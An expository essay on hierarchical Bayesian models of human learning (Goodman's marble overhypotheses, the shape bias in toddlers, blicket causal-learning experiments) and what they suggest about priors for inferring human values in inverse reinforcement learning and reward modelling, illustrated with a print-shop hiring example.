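# What hierarchical Bayesian models of human learning imply for inferring human values

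## Values, choices and Bayesian inference

Hierarchical Bayesian models describe learning at several levels at once. A learner draws a conclusion about each case and, from all the cases together, forms a general expectation about what cases of that kind are like. This expectation then shapes how the learner interprets the next case. Cognitive scientists use these models to explain how people learn causes and word meanings from very few examples.

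Designers of AI systems face a similar problem. They want a system to act on what people care about but can rarely write those values down, so they have the system infer them from what people choose or approve of. Any such inference, by a person or a machine, starts from assumptions about which values people are likely to hold. It is an open question whether a machine's assumptions should have the layered form that cognitive scientists attribute to those of human learners.

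A simple hiring decision illustrates most of the difficulty in inferring values from choices. Suppose the owner of a print shop hires her cousin over a better-qualified stranger. One of her employees wants to know what she cares about, because next month she will pick a shift leader and the employee's rival is the owner's nephew. The owner may put family before business, owe her aunt a favour, distrust people she has never met, or have given in to her mother. Each explanation fits the hire, but they lead to different guesses about whether she will pick the nephew.

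### Values, preferences and reward functions

A value is something a person cares about, stable enough to influence many of their choices and judgments. Models represent it as a number or weight on an outcome or a principle. A preference is a ranking of particular options, such as the owner's ranking of the cousin above the stranger that day. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) says values are supposed to be what people really care about. Preferences, by contrast, depend on people's current understanding of the options. If the owner had misread the stranger's CV, a second look might reverse her preference without changing her values.

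Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a preference ranking can also reflect impulse, addiction or social pressure, which are not values. In their example, someone who puts career before relationships looks the same from outside whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Similarly, the owner makes the same hire whether she loves her family or fears her mother.

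Much research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, overlooks this distinction. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and that 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. They drew the sample from papers citing four well-known works, most of which are about training AI from human feedback, so it is unsurprising that many of the papers relied on preferences. Their annotators also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the percentages are too high for this to change the overall finding.

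A reward function gives each situation or action a number for how good it is to the person. Economists speak of a utility function, and the two terms are interchangeable here. The owner's reward function might add the benefit to her relatives to the quality of the person she hires, with each multiplied by a weight. The weights represent her values in the model.

An observer can find only the values that the function includes. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) studied how people judge one another's motives from the way they divide money. They warn that if a function has no separate term for altruism, altruism will look like a dislike of inequality. By the same logic, if the function for the print shop has no term for family pressure, an observer will mistake the effect of the mother's insistence for the owner's devotion.

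### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how a rational observer should revise a belief when new data arrive. For a hypothesis h and data d,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the degree of belief in h before the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if h were true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the belief after the data. The sum in the denominator runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to 1. Because the prior and likelihood are multiplied, a hypothesis with a very low prior becomes probable only if the data fit it far better than they fit its rivals.

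Suppose the employee considers only two hypotheses. A "family-first" owner would hire the cousin in this situation with probability 0.73, and a "merit-first" owner with probability 0.12. From what he knows of shop owners, the employee gives family-first a prior of 0.3. After the hire,

P(family-first | hire) = (0.73 × 0.3) / (0.73 × 0.3 + 0.12 × 0.7) = 0.219 / 0.303 ≈ 0.72

The hire also raises his estimate of the chance that she will favour a relative in a choice like this one, from 30% to about 56% (0.72 × 0.73 + 0.28 × 0.12). A second hire of the same kind would raise his belief in family-first to 94%.

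The employee's conclusion depends a good deal on the prior. In a town where 60% of owners put family first, the same single hire would make the employee 90% confident that this owner does, but in a town where 5% do, only 24% confident. Some partiality is reasonable to expect. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* notes that many people are not impartial between family and strangers, and that they have different cooperative expectations for different relationships. This does not settle how much partiality to expect of this owner.

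### Softmax choice

The likelihoods of 0.73 and 0.12 came from a choice model, an assumed link from values to behaviour. The usual one is softmax choice, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(a′))

U(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β sets how closely choice follows utility. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β approaches infinity, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

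Let the stranger be worth 2 to the owner under either hypothesis, and the cousin 3 if she is family-first and 0 if she is merit-first. With β = 1 the formula yields the probabilities above. Other settings of β change what the employee can learn from the very same hire:

| β | P(hires cousin), family-first | P(hires cousin), merit-first | Posterior for family-first (prior 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
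| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

The more carefully an observer thinks people choose, the more the observer infers from a single act. How carefully people actually choose also affects how accurately their values can be inferred. Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairs in which one program divided payoffs over 24 rounds while another inferred the first program's level of altruism. By the last rounds, the inferred and true levels correlated at 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and at 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest.

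*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes two explanations for the randomness in people's choices. Economists usually assume that people choose the best option every time, for reasons the observer cannot fully see. If the unseen part of the utility follows a particular bell-like distribution, the choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. Other researchers treat the randomness as error. In the print shop example, the stranger may have been rude at the interview, which the observer did not see, or the owner may have chosen badly.

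Softmax is the default model of variable choice in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn by trial and error to earn reward. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives it from axioms, including the assumption that the odds between two options should not depend on what else is available. This assumption gives an implausible result when a second stranger applies with credentials identical to the first one's. The odds between the cousin and each stranger stay fixed, so a family-first owner's predicted chance of hiring her cousin drops from 0.73 to 0.58, although nothing has happened that should weaken her loyalty. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object more broadly that people depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise cannot represent.

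### Inverse reinforcement learning and reward models

Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which is obvious for chess, but nobody has a formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that observed behaviour appears to serve. Since an action can matter for what it leads to, the utility in the softmax formula becomes the action's long-run value. Rawat and Rust trace the method to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. They give Google Maps as its largest published application, where drivers' route preferences were estimated from 110 million trips. In the Bayesian version, which dates from 2007, the designer puts a prior over reward functions, uses softmax choice as the likelihood and computes a posterior. The posterior can be computed exactly only in a few special cases, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement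 Learning* (2026) notes, so researchers approximate it. The same kind of inference also serves as a theory of how people interpret each other's behaviour. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modelled people as inferring what someone wants, believes and can see from how that person moves around a space.

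A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons or ratings to score an AI system's outputs. It is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. An annotator picks one of two answers to a prompt, and the network learns scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of picking answer 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is equivalent to softmax choice between two options. Developers usually hold β fixed for all the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). Only differences between scores enter the formula, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of utility. The values-and-preferences problem also arises here. Annotators for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, considered helpfulness, honesty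 and harmlessness, but *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) observes that their judgments were combined into a single reward signal, which treated deep moral commitments and passing tastes alike.

### Why a prior is unavoidable

A vast number of reward functions fit a handful of choices, and some of them are absurd. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a function that gives a utility of one to exactly the sequence of actions the person took. In the print shop, that would mean an owner who cares only about hiring this cousin on this Tuesday. This function fits perfectly, but the employee would learn nothing from it about the nephew. Further choices rule out many reward functions, but some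 fit any amount of data. Something other than the data has to rank those that remain, and in Bayes' rule that can only be the prior.

The other reason is that most situations never come up. If ten yes-or-no features describe a hiring decision, such as whether the applicant is a relative, whether the shop is short of money, and whether anyone will find out, there are 1,024 kinds of decision, and the employee may see only five. Asking the owner questions would be of limited help. Edelman and colleagues argue that because the possible comparisons are endless, one already needs a theory of what values are like to choose which few to ask about. To find out whether someone has integrity, for example, one has to know to look at whether they keep promises under pressure.

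A flat prior over every outcome makes generalisation impossible, although it appears to assume the least. It gives each outcome its own utility, unrelated to the rest, and treats every number as equally likely. Evidence about one utility therefore changes the belief about that one only, so after watching the cousin's hire, the employee knows no more about nephews than before. A flat prior is not neutral either. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that spreading belief evenly over reward functions can make some ways of behaving more probable than others before any data arrive. Researchers do use flat priors over a set of candidate reward functions, as in *Showing versus Doing*, first published in 2016, but the choice of candidates then brings in the assumptions that the prior leaves out.

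A designer can instead fix an informative prior in advance, and a good one reduces the amount of data needed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tested a system that learns a person's reward function by querying them, using a prior that concentrated the system's uncertainty on the features whose weights were in doubt. Averaged over 20 configurations, this prior outperformed a standard one by 13.0% after five queries and by 11.3% after ten. But when the system misjudged which features were in doubt, it started out behind because it gave an expected weight of zero to things the person did care about. In the simulations by Stanley and colleagues, observers with narrow, confident priors also recovered the altruism of the noisiest choosers less well than observers with wide priors (a correlation of 0.80 versus 0.84).

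Or the observer can learn the prior. The employee's 0.3 had to come from somewhere, and a natural source is other shop owners. A hierarchical Bayesian model makes this explicit by treating the prior's own parameters as unknown. Write θᵢ for the values of person i, dᵢ for that person's choices and φ for the parameters that describe how values vary across people. Then

P(φ, θ₁, …, θₙ | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ P(φ) × Π P(θᵢ | φ) × P(dᵢ | θᵢ)

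where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π multiplies the terms for all n people. Every person's choices inform φ, and φ informs the estimate for each person, including one the observer has only just met. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), φ holds a group's average weights on moral principles along with the correlations among them, so that learning how much someone cares about one principle shifts the estimate for a related one. An employee who had noticed that owners who hire their cousins also tend to promote their nephews would have exactly the knowledge he needs. He would still need some P(φ) to begin with, so the assumptions move up a level, where many people's choices bear on them. Kemp (2007), in *The acquisition of inductive constraints*, takes a similar view of human learners: some of the constraints that let them go beyond their data are innate, and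 others they almost certainly learn.

Experiments can show whether people learn this way, about concepts and causes as well as about each other's wants and morals. Whether machines that infer values should do the same is a separate question. The idea that an AI system should hold a probability distribution over possible utility functions goes back at least to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey, which LessWrong summarises in its entry on value learning, but that idea leaves the shape of the distribution open. Even if people do learn this way, it would not follow that machines should, because a machine may have the choices of millions of people to learn from, where the employee has a few shop owners, and because some of what people learn to expect of one another is prejudice.

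## How learners acquire their own priors about concepts

People can learn a prior for a new case from earlier cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave an example in 1955. Someone empties several bags from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble is very little evidence about a whole bag, but most people would bet that the rest are black too, because every bag so far has held one colour. Goodman called the belief that each bag holds one colour an overhypothesis. The term now covers any abstract knowledge that determines which hypotheses are likely at the level below. In this example, the overhypothesis makes a mixed bag unlikely but leaves the colour of the new bag open until a marble is drawn.

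*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned the example into a model small enough to work through by hand. An earlier version, *Learning Overhypotheses* (2006), answered the common complaint that Bayesian theories of the mind can fit almost any result if the modeller picks the right prior. In a hierarchical model, learning an overhypothesis amounts to learning a prior, so the modeller no longer has to supply it.

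### The marble model

The model has three levels above the data:

| Level | Symbol | Meaning | How the learner gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | yᵢ | How many marbles of each colour came out of bag i | Observes it |
| 1 | θᵢ | The share of each colour in bag i | Infers it |
| 2 | α and β | How mixed bags tend to be, and the colour mix of the whole stack | Infers them |
| 3 | λ | What to expect of α and β | Starts with it |

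The model describes, from the top level down, how the stack of bags might have come about. At the top level, Kemp and colleagues treat every overall colour mix β as equally likely and give α an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which slightly favours bags of mostly one colour. Together α and β define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over proportions, from which each bag gets its own colour mix θ. Each marble is then a random draw from its bag. When α is small, almost every bag is close to one colour, and β sets the proportion of bags that are mostly black rather than mostly white. When α is large, each bag has roughly the same mix as the whole stack. The learner reasons in the opposite direction, using the marbles to infer θ, α and β at the same time.

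Suppose for the moment that the learner already knows α and β. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next marble from it is black is

P(next is black | one black) = (1 + α × β_black) / (1 + α)

The formula works as if the learner had drawn α imaginary marbles from the bag, a share β_black of them black, and then added the real one. If α = 0.1 and β_black = 0.5, the imaginary marbles count for a tenth of a real marble, and the probability that the next marble is black is 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. If α = 10 and β_black = 0.25, the ten imaginary marbles outweigh the real one, and the probability is 3.5/11, or about 0.32. That is not much more than the 0.25 the learner would have guessed before drawing anything.

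In practice the learner has to work out α from the earlier bags, and even two marbles from the same bag provide some evidence. If half the marbles in the stack are black, the formula also gives a chance of about 0.95 that the second marble matches the first when α is 0.1, and 0.75 when α is 1. Each matching pair therefore favours an α of 0.1 over an α of 1 by a factor of about 1.27. One pair is weak evidence, but matching pairs from 32 different bags favour the smaller α by about 2,200 to 1.

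A model with fixed α and β cannot learn in this way. Given α and β, the bags are independent, so earlier bags can affect the prediction for a new one only by changing the learner's beliefs about α or β. Kemp and colleagues built a fixed model for comparison, with both parameters at their prior averages (α = 1, β_black = 0.5). After one black marble is drawn from a new bag, this model gives a 0.75 probability that the next will be black, whether the previous 20 bags were all uniform or all mixed. After 20 uniform bags, the hierarchical model gives a probability of 0.99, because it has inferred an α well below 0.1.

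A non-hierarchical model could make the same predictions if its prior covered the colour mixes of all the bags jointly, but this prior would be extremely complicated to write out directly. The hierarchical model produces the same prior from two simple distributions, one for α and one for β.

### The Barratos task

People reason about unfamiliar groups in much the same way. In an experiment that Nisbett and colleagues published in 1983, 46 University of Michigan students imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island. They read about one, three or 20 brown, obese men from a tribe called the Barratos, then estimated what percentage of the tribe's men were brown and what percentage were obese. After reading about one man, students most often answered 100% for skin colour, so further examples could add little. Their estimates for obesity were lower and rose with the number of men they read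 about.

The students' explanations fit the idea of an overhypothesis. Thirty-one of the 46 justified their answer about colour by saying that members of a tribe are alike in colour, and 31 justified their answer about obesity by saying that weight varies. Those who thought weight varied estimated the obesity rate at 53% on average, compared with 79% for the five who thought weight was uniform.

Kemp and colleagues replaced bags with tribes and gave their model 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Skin colour was the same throughout each tribe, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. The model then generalised from one new tribesman much as the students had, confidently about colour and cautiously about weight. With α = 10 and β = 0.25, as in the earlier example, it would take six obese men in a row for the model to predict that most of the tribe was obese. But the modellers chose the 20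 tribes themselves, and nobody knows what the students had seen or heard of tribes. The simulation therefore shows that experience of this kind would be enough to produce the students' answers, but not that they had learned their overhypotheses from it.

### The shape bias

Researchers can observe an overhypothesis forming in toddlers. By about 24 months, English-speaking children who learn a name for a new object extend it to objects of the same shape more readily than to objects of the same colour or texture. A child who hears "mug" for a red mug will use it for a blue mug but not for a red ball. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It is an overhypothesis because it applies to names the child has never heard before.

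In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) taught the shape bias to children too young to have it. Eight 17-month-olds came in once a week for seven weeks to play with objects that had invented names such as "zup" and "dax". Each of the four names applied to two objects, which matched in shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter named each object at least ten times per session. Another eight children had no training. Afterwards, the experimenter held up an object, named it, and asked the child to find another one among three unfamiliar objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The first test used the trained names and objects, and the second used new ones.

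The trained children also learned more object names at home. According to checklists their parents filled in, they gained about 41 over eight weeks, against 14 for the untrained children, while both groups gained similar numbers of other words. Parents who had watched the sessions might have practised at home, so a second experiment compared three groups of eight children who all had similar visits. One group received the original training, another played with the same objects without hearing names, and the third learned names for categories based on colour or texture instead of shape.

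| Group | Correct matches, trained categories | Shape matches, new categories |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
| Untrained, first experiment | 36% | 34% |
| Same training, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| Shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |
| Colour and texture categories with names | 67% | 34% |

Guessing would give 33%. Every trained group had learned something about the categories it had played with, but only those who had heard names for shape-based categories applied what they had learned to new objects and showed the faster growth in vocabulary. The groups were very small, so the exact percentages mean little, but the successful training worked twice.

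To simulate these results, a model must handle shapes it has never encountered. Goodman's stack fits both the belief that each bag holds one colour and the narrower belief that each bag is either all black or all white. If a green marble turns up, only someone with the more general belief will expect the rest of the bag to be green. Kemp and colleagues therefore allow for more colours, textures and shapes than appear in training. Even if the learner thought that only 1% of the stack was green, an α of 0.1 would put the chance of drawing a second green marble from a bag at 0.91 after the first. With a separate α for each property, their model learned from the eight training objects that shape is uniform within categories and that colour and texture are not. It preferred shape matches in both tests, slightly more so for the trained categories, as the children did.

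The model fails to predict the result for the group that heard no names. In the model, a name only indicates which objects belong together, so children who understood that the paired objects belonged together should have learned the shape bias without names. Smith and colleagues conclude that names are crucial to learning the bias. Kemp and colleagues accept that a better model might need a special role for language, but suggest that the children may not have realised that each pair was meant to be a category. They propose telling children that two objects are the same kind of thing without naming the kind, which would show whether children need the name itself or only need to know that the objects form a category.

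A shape bias for everything would mislead a child about sand or milk, which are classified by material rather than shape. Kemp and colleagues therefore extended the model so that categories can fall into broader kinds, each with its own α and β. The model is not told how many kinds there are or which categories belong to which, but its prior favours a small number. Given two examples of each of four categories, two solid and two non-solid, it inferred two kinds. It then matched a new solid object by shape and a new non-solid one by material.

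Other studies support the claim that experience influences the bias. Jara-Ettinger, Levy and colleagues, in *The origins of the shape bias*, found that children and adults in the United States extend new names by shape more than speakers of Tsimane' in the Bolivian Amazon do. Sim, Yuan and Xu, in *Acquiring Word Learning Biases*, used one short session with relatively few objects to teach three-year-olds a naming bias based on something other than shape. The meta-analysis *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias* pooled 71 studies and confirmed that the bias exists, but found signs of publication bias and very large differences between studies. It also found no support for the bias changing with age, which counts somewhat against a theory in which children build it up from the nouns they learn. Most of the studies tested English speakers, and their procedures varied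 so much that the pooled results could not show which theory of the bias's origin is right.

### Tests with boxes

Experiments closer to Goodman's original example avoid the complications of language. Dewar and Xu (2010), in *Induction, Overhypothesis, and the Origin of Abstract Knowledge*, showed nine-month-olds an experimenter drawing four objects from each of three boxes. The objects from any one box had the same shape but different colours. From a fourth box she then drew an object of a new shape, followed by a second object of either the same shape or a different one. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and these infants looked at the mismatched pair for 14.3 seconds on average and at the matched pair for 11.3 seconds. The difference disappeared when they saw her take the mismatched object from an earlier box that held that shape, so a general preference for mismatched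 pairs does not explain the first result. A second experiment, in which each box held objects of a single colour, had a similar result.

In *Evidence for abstract representations in children but not capuchin monkeys*, Felsche, Stevens and colleagues (2023) tested whether learners can use an overhypothesis to make decisions, which longer looking does not show. They describe their study as the first direct test of the marble model. They showed 80 four- and five-year-olds samples from three boxes of stickers. For half the children, each box held one type of sticker, and for the rest, each box held strips of one length. The children then saw one sample from each of two new boxes. One was a short strip of animals, which they liked, and the other was a long strip of plain shapes, which they liked less. They then chose which box the next, hidden sample would come from. If each box holds one type,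 the animal box is the better choice. If each box holds one length, the other box is better because it should give another long strip.

The researchers added a softmax choice rule to the marble model and estimated how much the children liked each sticker from their earlier choices. Children chose the animal box 71% of the time when each box held one type and 45% of the time when each box held one length. A model that learned about boxes in general predicted these choices better than one that learned about each box separately. But the 45% does not differ reliably from guessing, so there is only weak evidence that the children learned the rule about length. They may have expected things in boxes to be sorted by type, which would be an overhypothesis from earlier experience. Eleven capuchin monkeys did a similar task with food and chose at random under both rules.

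### When abstract knowledge comes first

Smith and colleagues describe the shape bias as developing from the bottom up. A child learns names for individual things, then what all cups or all balls have in common, and only then what named categories have in common. In the marble model, the specific and general levels develop together, and which becomes certain sooner depends on the data.

Kemp and colleagues demonstrate this with 64 marbles, half of them black, from bags that each hold a single colour. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, the model's estimates are nearly certain for those two bags but much less certain for bags in general. With two marbles from each of 32 bags, its estimates are less certain for any one bag and far more certain for bags in general. The difference comes from the likelihoods. If β_black is 0.5, the two large samples favour α = 0.1 over α = 1 by only about 17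 to 1, compared with 2,200 to 1 for the 32 pairs. One marble from each of 64 bags provides no evidence about α, because there is no second marble from the same bag to compare it with. On this account, the best way to teach the shape bias is to show two examples each from as many categories as possible.

A learner can be more confident about a general pattern than about any of the particular cases behind it. Suppose a learner draws one pair from each of 32 bags, and 22 pairs are mixed, five are all white and five are all black. The learner cannot say much about the contents of any one bag but can be fairly sure that bags in this stack are mixed. Kemp and colleagues argue that children may learn some things this way so early that the knowledge looks innate. For example, a child could become confident about a general property of grammar from thousands of sentences while understanding few of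 them well.

Researchers of causal learning call this advantage the "blessing of abstraction", but the psychologist Samuel Gershman notes that it is not guaranteed. The abstract level draws on evidence from many cases, but each observation is more informative about the particular level because fewer random steps separate that level from the data. If the cases vary widely, pooling them adds little evidence about the abstract level, and people can learn it after the particulars. In his experiment, changing how much the cases varied changed how quickly people learned the abstract knowledge.

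### What constrains the top level

If a learner needs a prior to learn about bags and a higher-level prior to learn that prior, the levels could go on forever. Kemp and colleagues stop at the third level and fix it in advance. They see no principled reason to stop there and suggest adding levels until the top one is simple enough to be plausibly innate. They do not claim that this removes the need for initial knowledge, but they hope that whatever remains will be so simple that nobody objects to it. They leave open whether hierarchical models can achieve this in general.

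The hope is reasonable for the marbles, because the predictions keep the same pattern when λ changes, and evidence of 2,200 to 1 for a small α would overcome all but an extreme prior against it. But the model also assumes that colour, texture and shape are the properties to track, that they vary independently, and that a single number can describe how mixed the bags are. If the bags were sorted by weight, a learner who tracked only colour would not discover this, however many marbles they saw. Lucas (2022) warns in *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 15* that such hand-picked forms may not be enough to capture the flexibility of human thinking.

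Learners may also be able to acquire some of the properties. Smith and colleagues cite simulations in which a system with no separate dimension for shape develops one as it learns categories. They leave open whether children start with a representation of shape or build one by learning names.

Those simulations come from the connectionist tradition, which explains learning with networks of simple connected units. In 2005, Colunga and Smith published a network that acquired a shape bias for solid things and a material bias for non-solid ones, as the marble model does. Kemp and colleagues object that such networks do not clearly separate abstract from particular knowledge, so it is hard to tell which overhypothesis a successful network has learned. They also point out that the network groups objects by how similar their internal representations are, although similar things can belong to different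 categories. Finally, they argued that networks do not extend naturally to structured knowledge such as grammars and family trees, but this objection is less persuasive now that neural networks write fluent prose and working programs.

The two approaches are partly compatible. The marble model defines what a learner should conclude from the data but not how a brain might compute it, while the network is a proposed mechanism. Kemp and colleagues grant that the network probably approximates some statistical inference, though not necessarily the right one. Both models predict the toddlers' choices, so those choices cannot show whether a child has anything resembling α in their head.

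### From bags to people

The marble model can be applied to people by treating each person as a bag and each kind of choice as a colour. For the employee in the print shop, each shop owner is a bag and each hire is a marble, either "relative" or "stranger". Then θ is one owner's tendency to hire relatives, β is the mix across all owners, and α is how mixed each owner's choices tend to be. After the cousin's hire, the employee put the chance that the owner would favour a relative again at 56%, which matches the formula's result for a β of 0.3 and an α of about 1.7. If he had noticed that owners almost always stick to one policy, his estimate would have been 94%, using an α of 0.1 and the same β. If he had noticed that they decide case by case, it would have been 36%, using an α of 10.

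This works only if he has several choices from each of several owners. One hire from each of 64 shops would show how common it is to favour relatives, but not whether any owner does so consistently. He must also sort the choices correctly. This is harder than sorting marbles by colour, because he has to judge whether hiring a cousin and promoting a nephew are the same kind of choice. If owners actually hire whoever will work late without complaint, related or not, he would find a mixture of relatives and strangers in every shop and wrongly conclude that owners have no consistent policy.

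The model needs each person's tendency to stay fairly stable, or else some account of how it changes, because the outcome of a choice can change a person's tendency, whereas drawing a marble does not change the bag. For example, an owner whose cousin turns out to be lazy may never hire family again. Even a stable tendency does not reveal what the owner values, because devotion and family pressure can produce the same θ. To infer values from θ, the employee also needs a choice model. Felsche and colleagues could use a simple softmax rule because they had separately measured what the children liked.

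The new person must also resemble the earlier ones in the relevant way. What the employee has learned from family firms may not apply to the manager of a chain store. The extension that sorts categories into kinds can help, and Lucas points out that the same mathematics can sort people into clusters, each with its own parameters. People sometimes misjudge how varied a group is. In an experiment that Quattrone and Jones published in 1980, students at Princeton and Rutgers saw one student make a choice and estimated how many others at that student's university would do the same. They generalised more readily when the student came from the other university, treating the group they knew less about as more uniform.

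## Causal learning and how far the Bayesian models can be trusted

People learning about causes have to work out how causes combine as well as which ones are present. Some lamps with two switches come on when either switch is down, and others only when both are. If pressing one switch does nothing, an either-switch lamp must have a fault, but a both-switches lamp may be working. Motives can combine in the same ways. Suppose the owner of the print shop once turned a nephew away. If loyalty alone is enough to make an owner hire a relative, the refusal is strong evidence that she lacks it. If owners hire relatives only when they feel loyal and can also afford the wage, she may just have been short of money.

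Psychologists call a causal relationship disjunctive when any one cause is enough to produce the effect, and conjunctive when two causes have to act together. A hierarchical model treats the form of the relationship as an overhypothesis, much as the marble model treats the uniformity of bags. The learner infers which things are causes in each case, and infers from many cases whether causes of that kind tend to act disjunctively or conjunctively.

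### The blicket experiments

*Acquired Abstract knowledge in causal induction* (Lucas, 2010) reports five experiments that Lucas and the psychologist Thomas Griffiths ran with students at Berkeley. In most of them, the students saw some blocks and a box that could light up and play a tune. The experimenter told them that some blocks were "blickets", an invented word, and that the box responded to a property blickets had, then left them to work out the rest. The experimenter controlled the box with a hidden foot switch.

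The training used three blocks, A, B and C, alone and in pairs. In the conjunctive condition, the box lit up only for A and C together. In the disjunctive condition, it lit up whenever A was on it. All the students then saw the same test with three new blocks. D alone failed to light the box three times, E alone failed once, and D and F together lit it twice. If one blicket is enough, F must have lit the box, and D is not a blicket. If the box needs two, D and F are both blickets, and E may or may not be one.

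A simplified calculation shows how the training should affect the test. Let each block have an even chance of being a blicket. Under the disjunctive rule, let each blicket set off the box 80% of the time, and under the conjunctive rule, let two blickets always set it off and one never do so. The conjunctive training is then about 15 times as probable under the conjunctive rule as under the disjunctive one. The test events favour the conjunctive rule too, by about 2.6 to 1. The probability that D is a blicket still depends heavily on how plausible the learner found the conjunctive rule at the start:

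| Initial belief in the conjunctive rule | D is a blicket, without training | D is a blicket, after conjunctive training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 98% |
| 10% | 24% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 29% |

After disjunctive training, the probability is 2% in every row, because A lit the box alone, which the conjunctive rule forbids.

In the first experiment, Lucas and Griffiths told 57 students which training blocks were blickets. On a scale from 0 to 10, students with conjunctive training rated D above 5 on average, and those with disjunctive training rated it much lower. In the second, 102 students had to identify the blickets themselves, and the training had a smaller effect. The calculation suggests that the effect was smaller because these students weren't told that A and C were both blickets. Knowing this makes it very hard to explain under the disjunctive rule why each block failed alone, and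 raises the evidence for the conjunctive rule from 15:1 to about 650:1.

The model that Lucas and Griffiths tested covers many rules between these two. It gives the probability that the box lights up with n blickets on it as

P(lights up | n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g × (n − b)))

where b is the number of blickets at which the box is as likely to light up as not, and g sets how sharply the probability rises around that number. With a large g, a b of 0.5 gives the disjunctive rule and a b of 1.5 the conjunctive one. The learner starts with a prior over b and g and updates it during training.

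The hierarchical model's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.38 in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. Two standard formulas for the strength of a cause, which carry nothing over from training to test, had errors of 5.83 and 4.03. A fairer comparison is with the best possible predictions that ignore the training, which had errors of 3.97 and 0.63. In the second experiment, these predictions correlated with the students' ratings at 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the hierarchical model, so the high correlation by itself is weak evidence for the hierarchical model. The change in D's rating is better evidence, because no model that ignores the training can produce it.

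In the second experiment, some students saw A light the box alone but fail when paired with B. The model wrongly predicted that they would conclude the box was unreliable. Only three of the 23 who gave an understandable explanation mentioned anything like this. Lucas and Griffiths suspected that the rest were looking for a complicated rule with no exceptions. They ran a third experiment in which they told or showed people that the box sometimes failed, and the ratings then followed the predicted pattern. In a fourth experiment, students rated D at 3.8 if A had worked alone once in six attempts and at 1.8 if it had worked five times. The higher rating makes sense because three failures are weaker evidence against D when the box is unreliable.

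The students' learning was partly tied to its setting. In the fifth experiment, some read about the box and others about a cat that was afraid of certain rodents. Conjunctive training affected the test much more when the training and the test shared a setting. People also learn what kinds of causes there are. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes experiments by Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2010) in which objects fell into unlabelled groups with different effects on a machine. Participants assigned a new object to one of the groups on very little evidence, and revised the groups when later observations kept contradicting them.

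### Children and adults

If experience makes people expect disjunctive causes, children should find conjunctive ones easier to accept. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*, gave the blicket task to children of about four and five and to undergraduates. The table gives the share of judgments in which each group called D a blicket:

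| Experiment and training | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| First, conjunctive | 66% | 23% |
| First, disjunctive | 19% | 6% |
| Second, conjunctive | 92% | 25% |
| Second, disjunctive | 32% | 11% |

To check whether the children were confused, or readier to call anything a blicket, the researchers also asked participants in the second experiment which blocks they would use to turn the machine on. After conjunctive training, 21 of 25 children chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. The researchers also changed the test so that D and E had each been on the machine for as many successes as failures. The children still called D a blicket more often than E, so they were not simply picking the blocks they associated with the tune. In a third experiment, adults saw flowers that made a toy bear sneeze, in case they had special expectations about machines. None of the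 27 identified the flower that corresponded to D.

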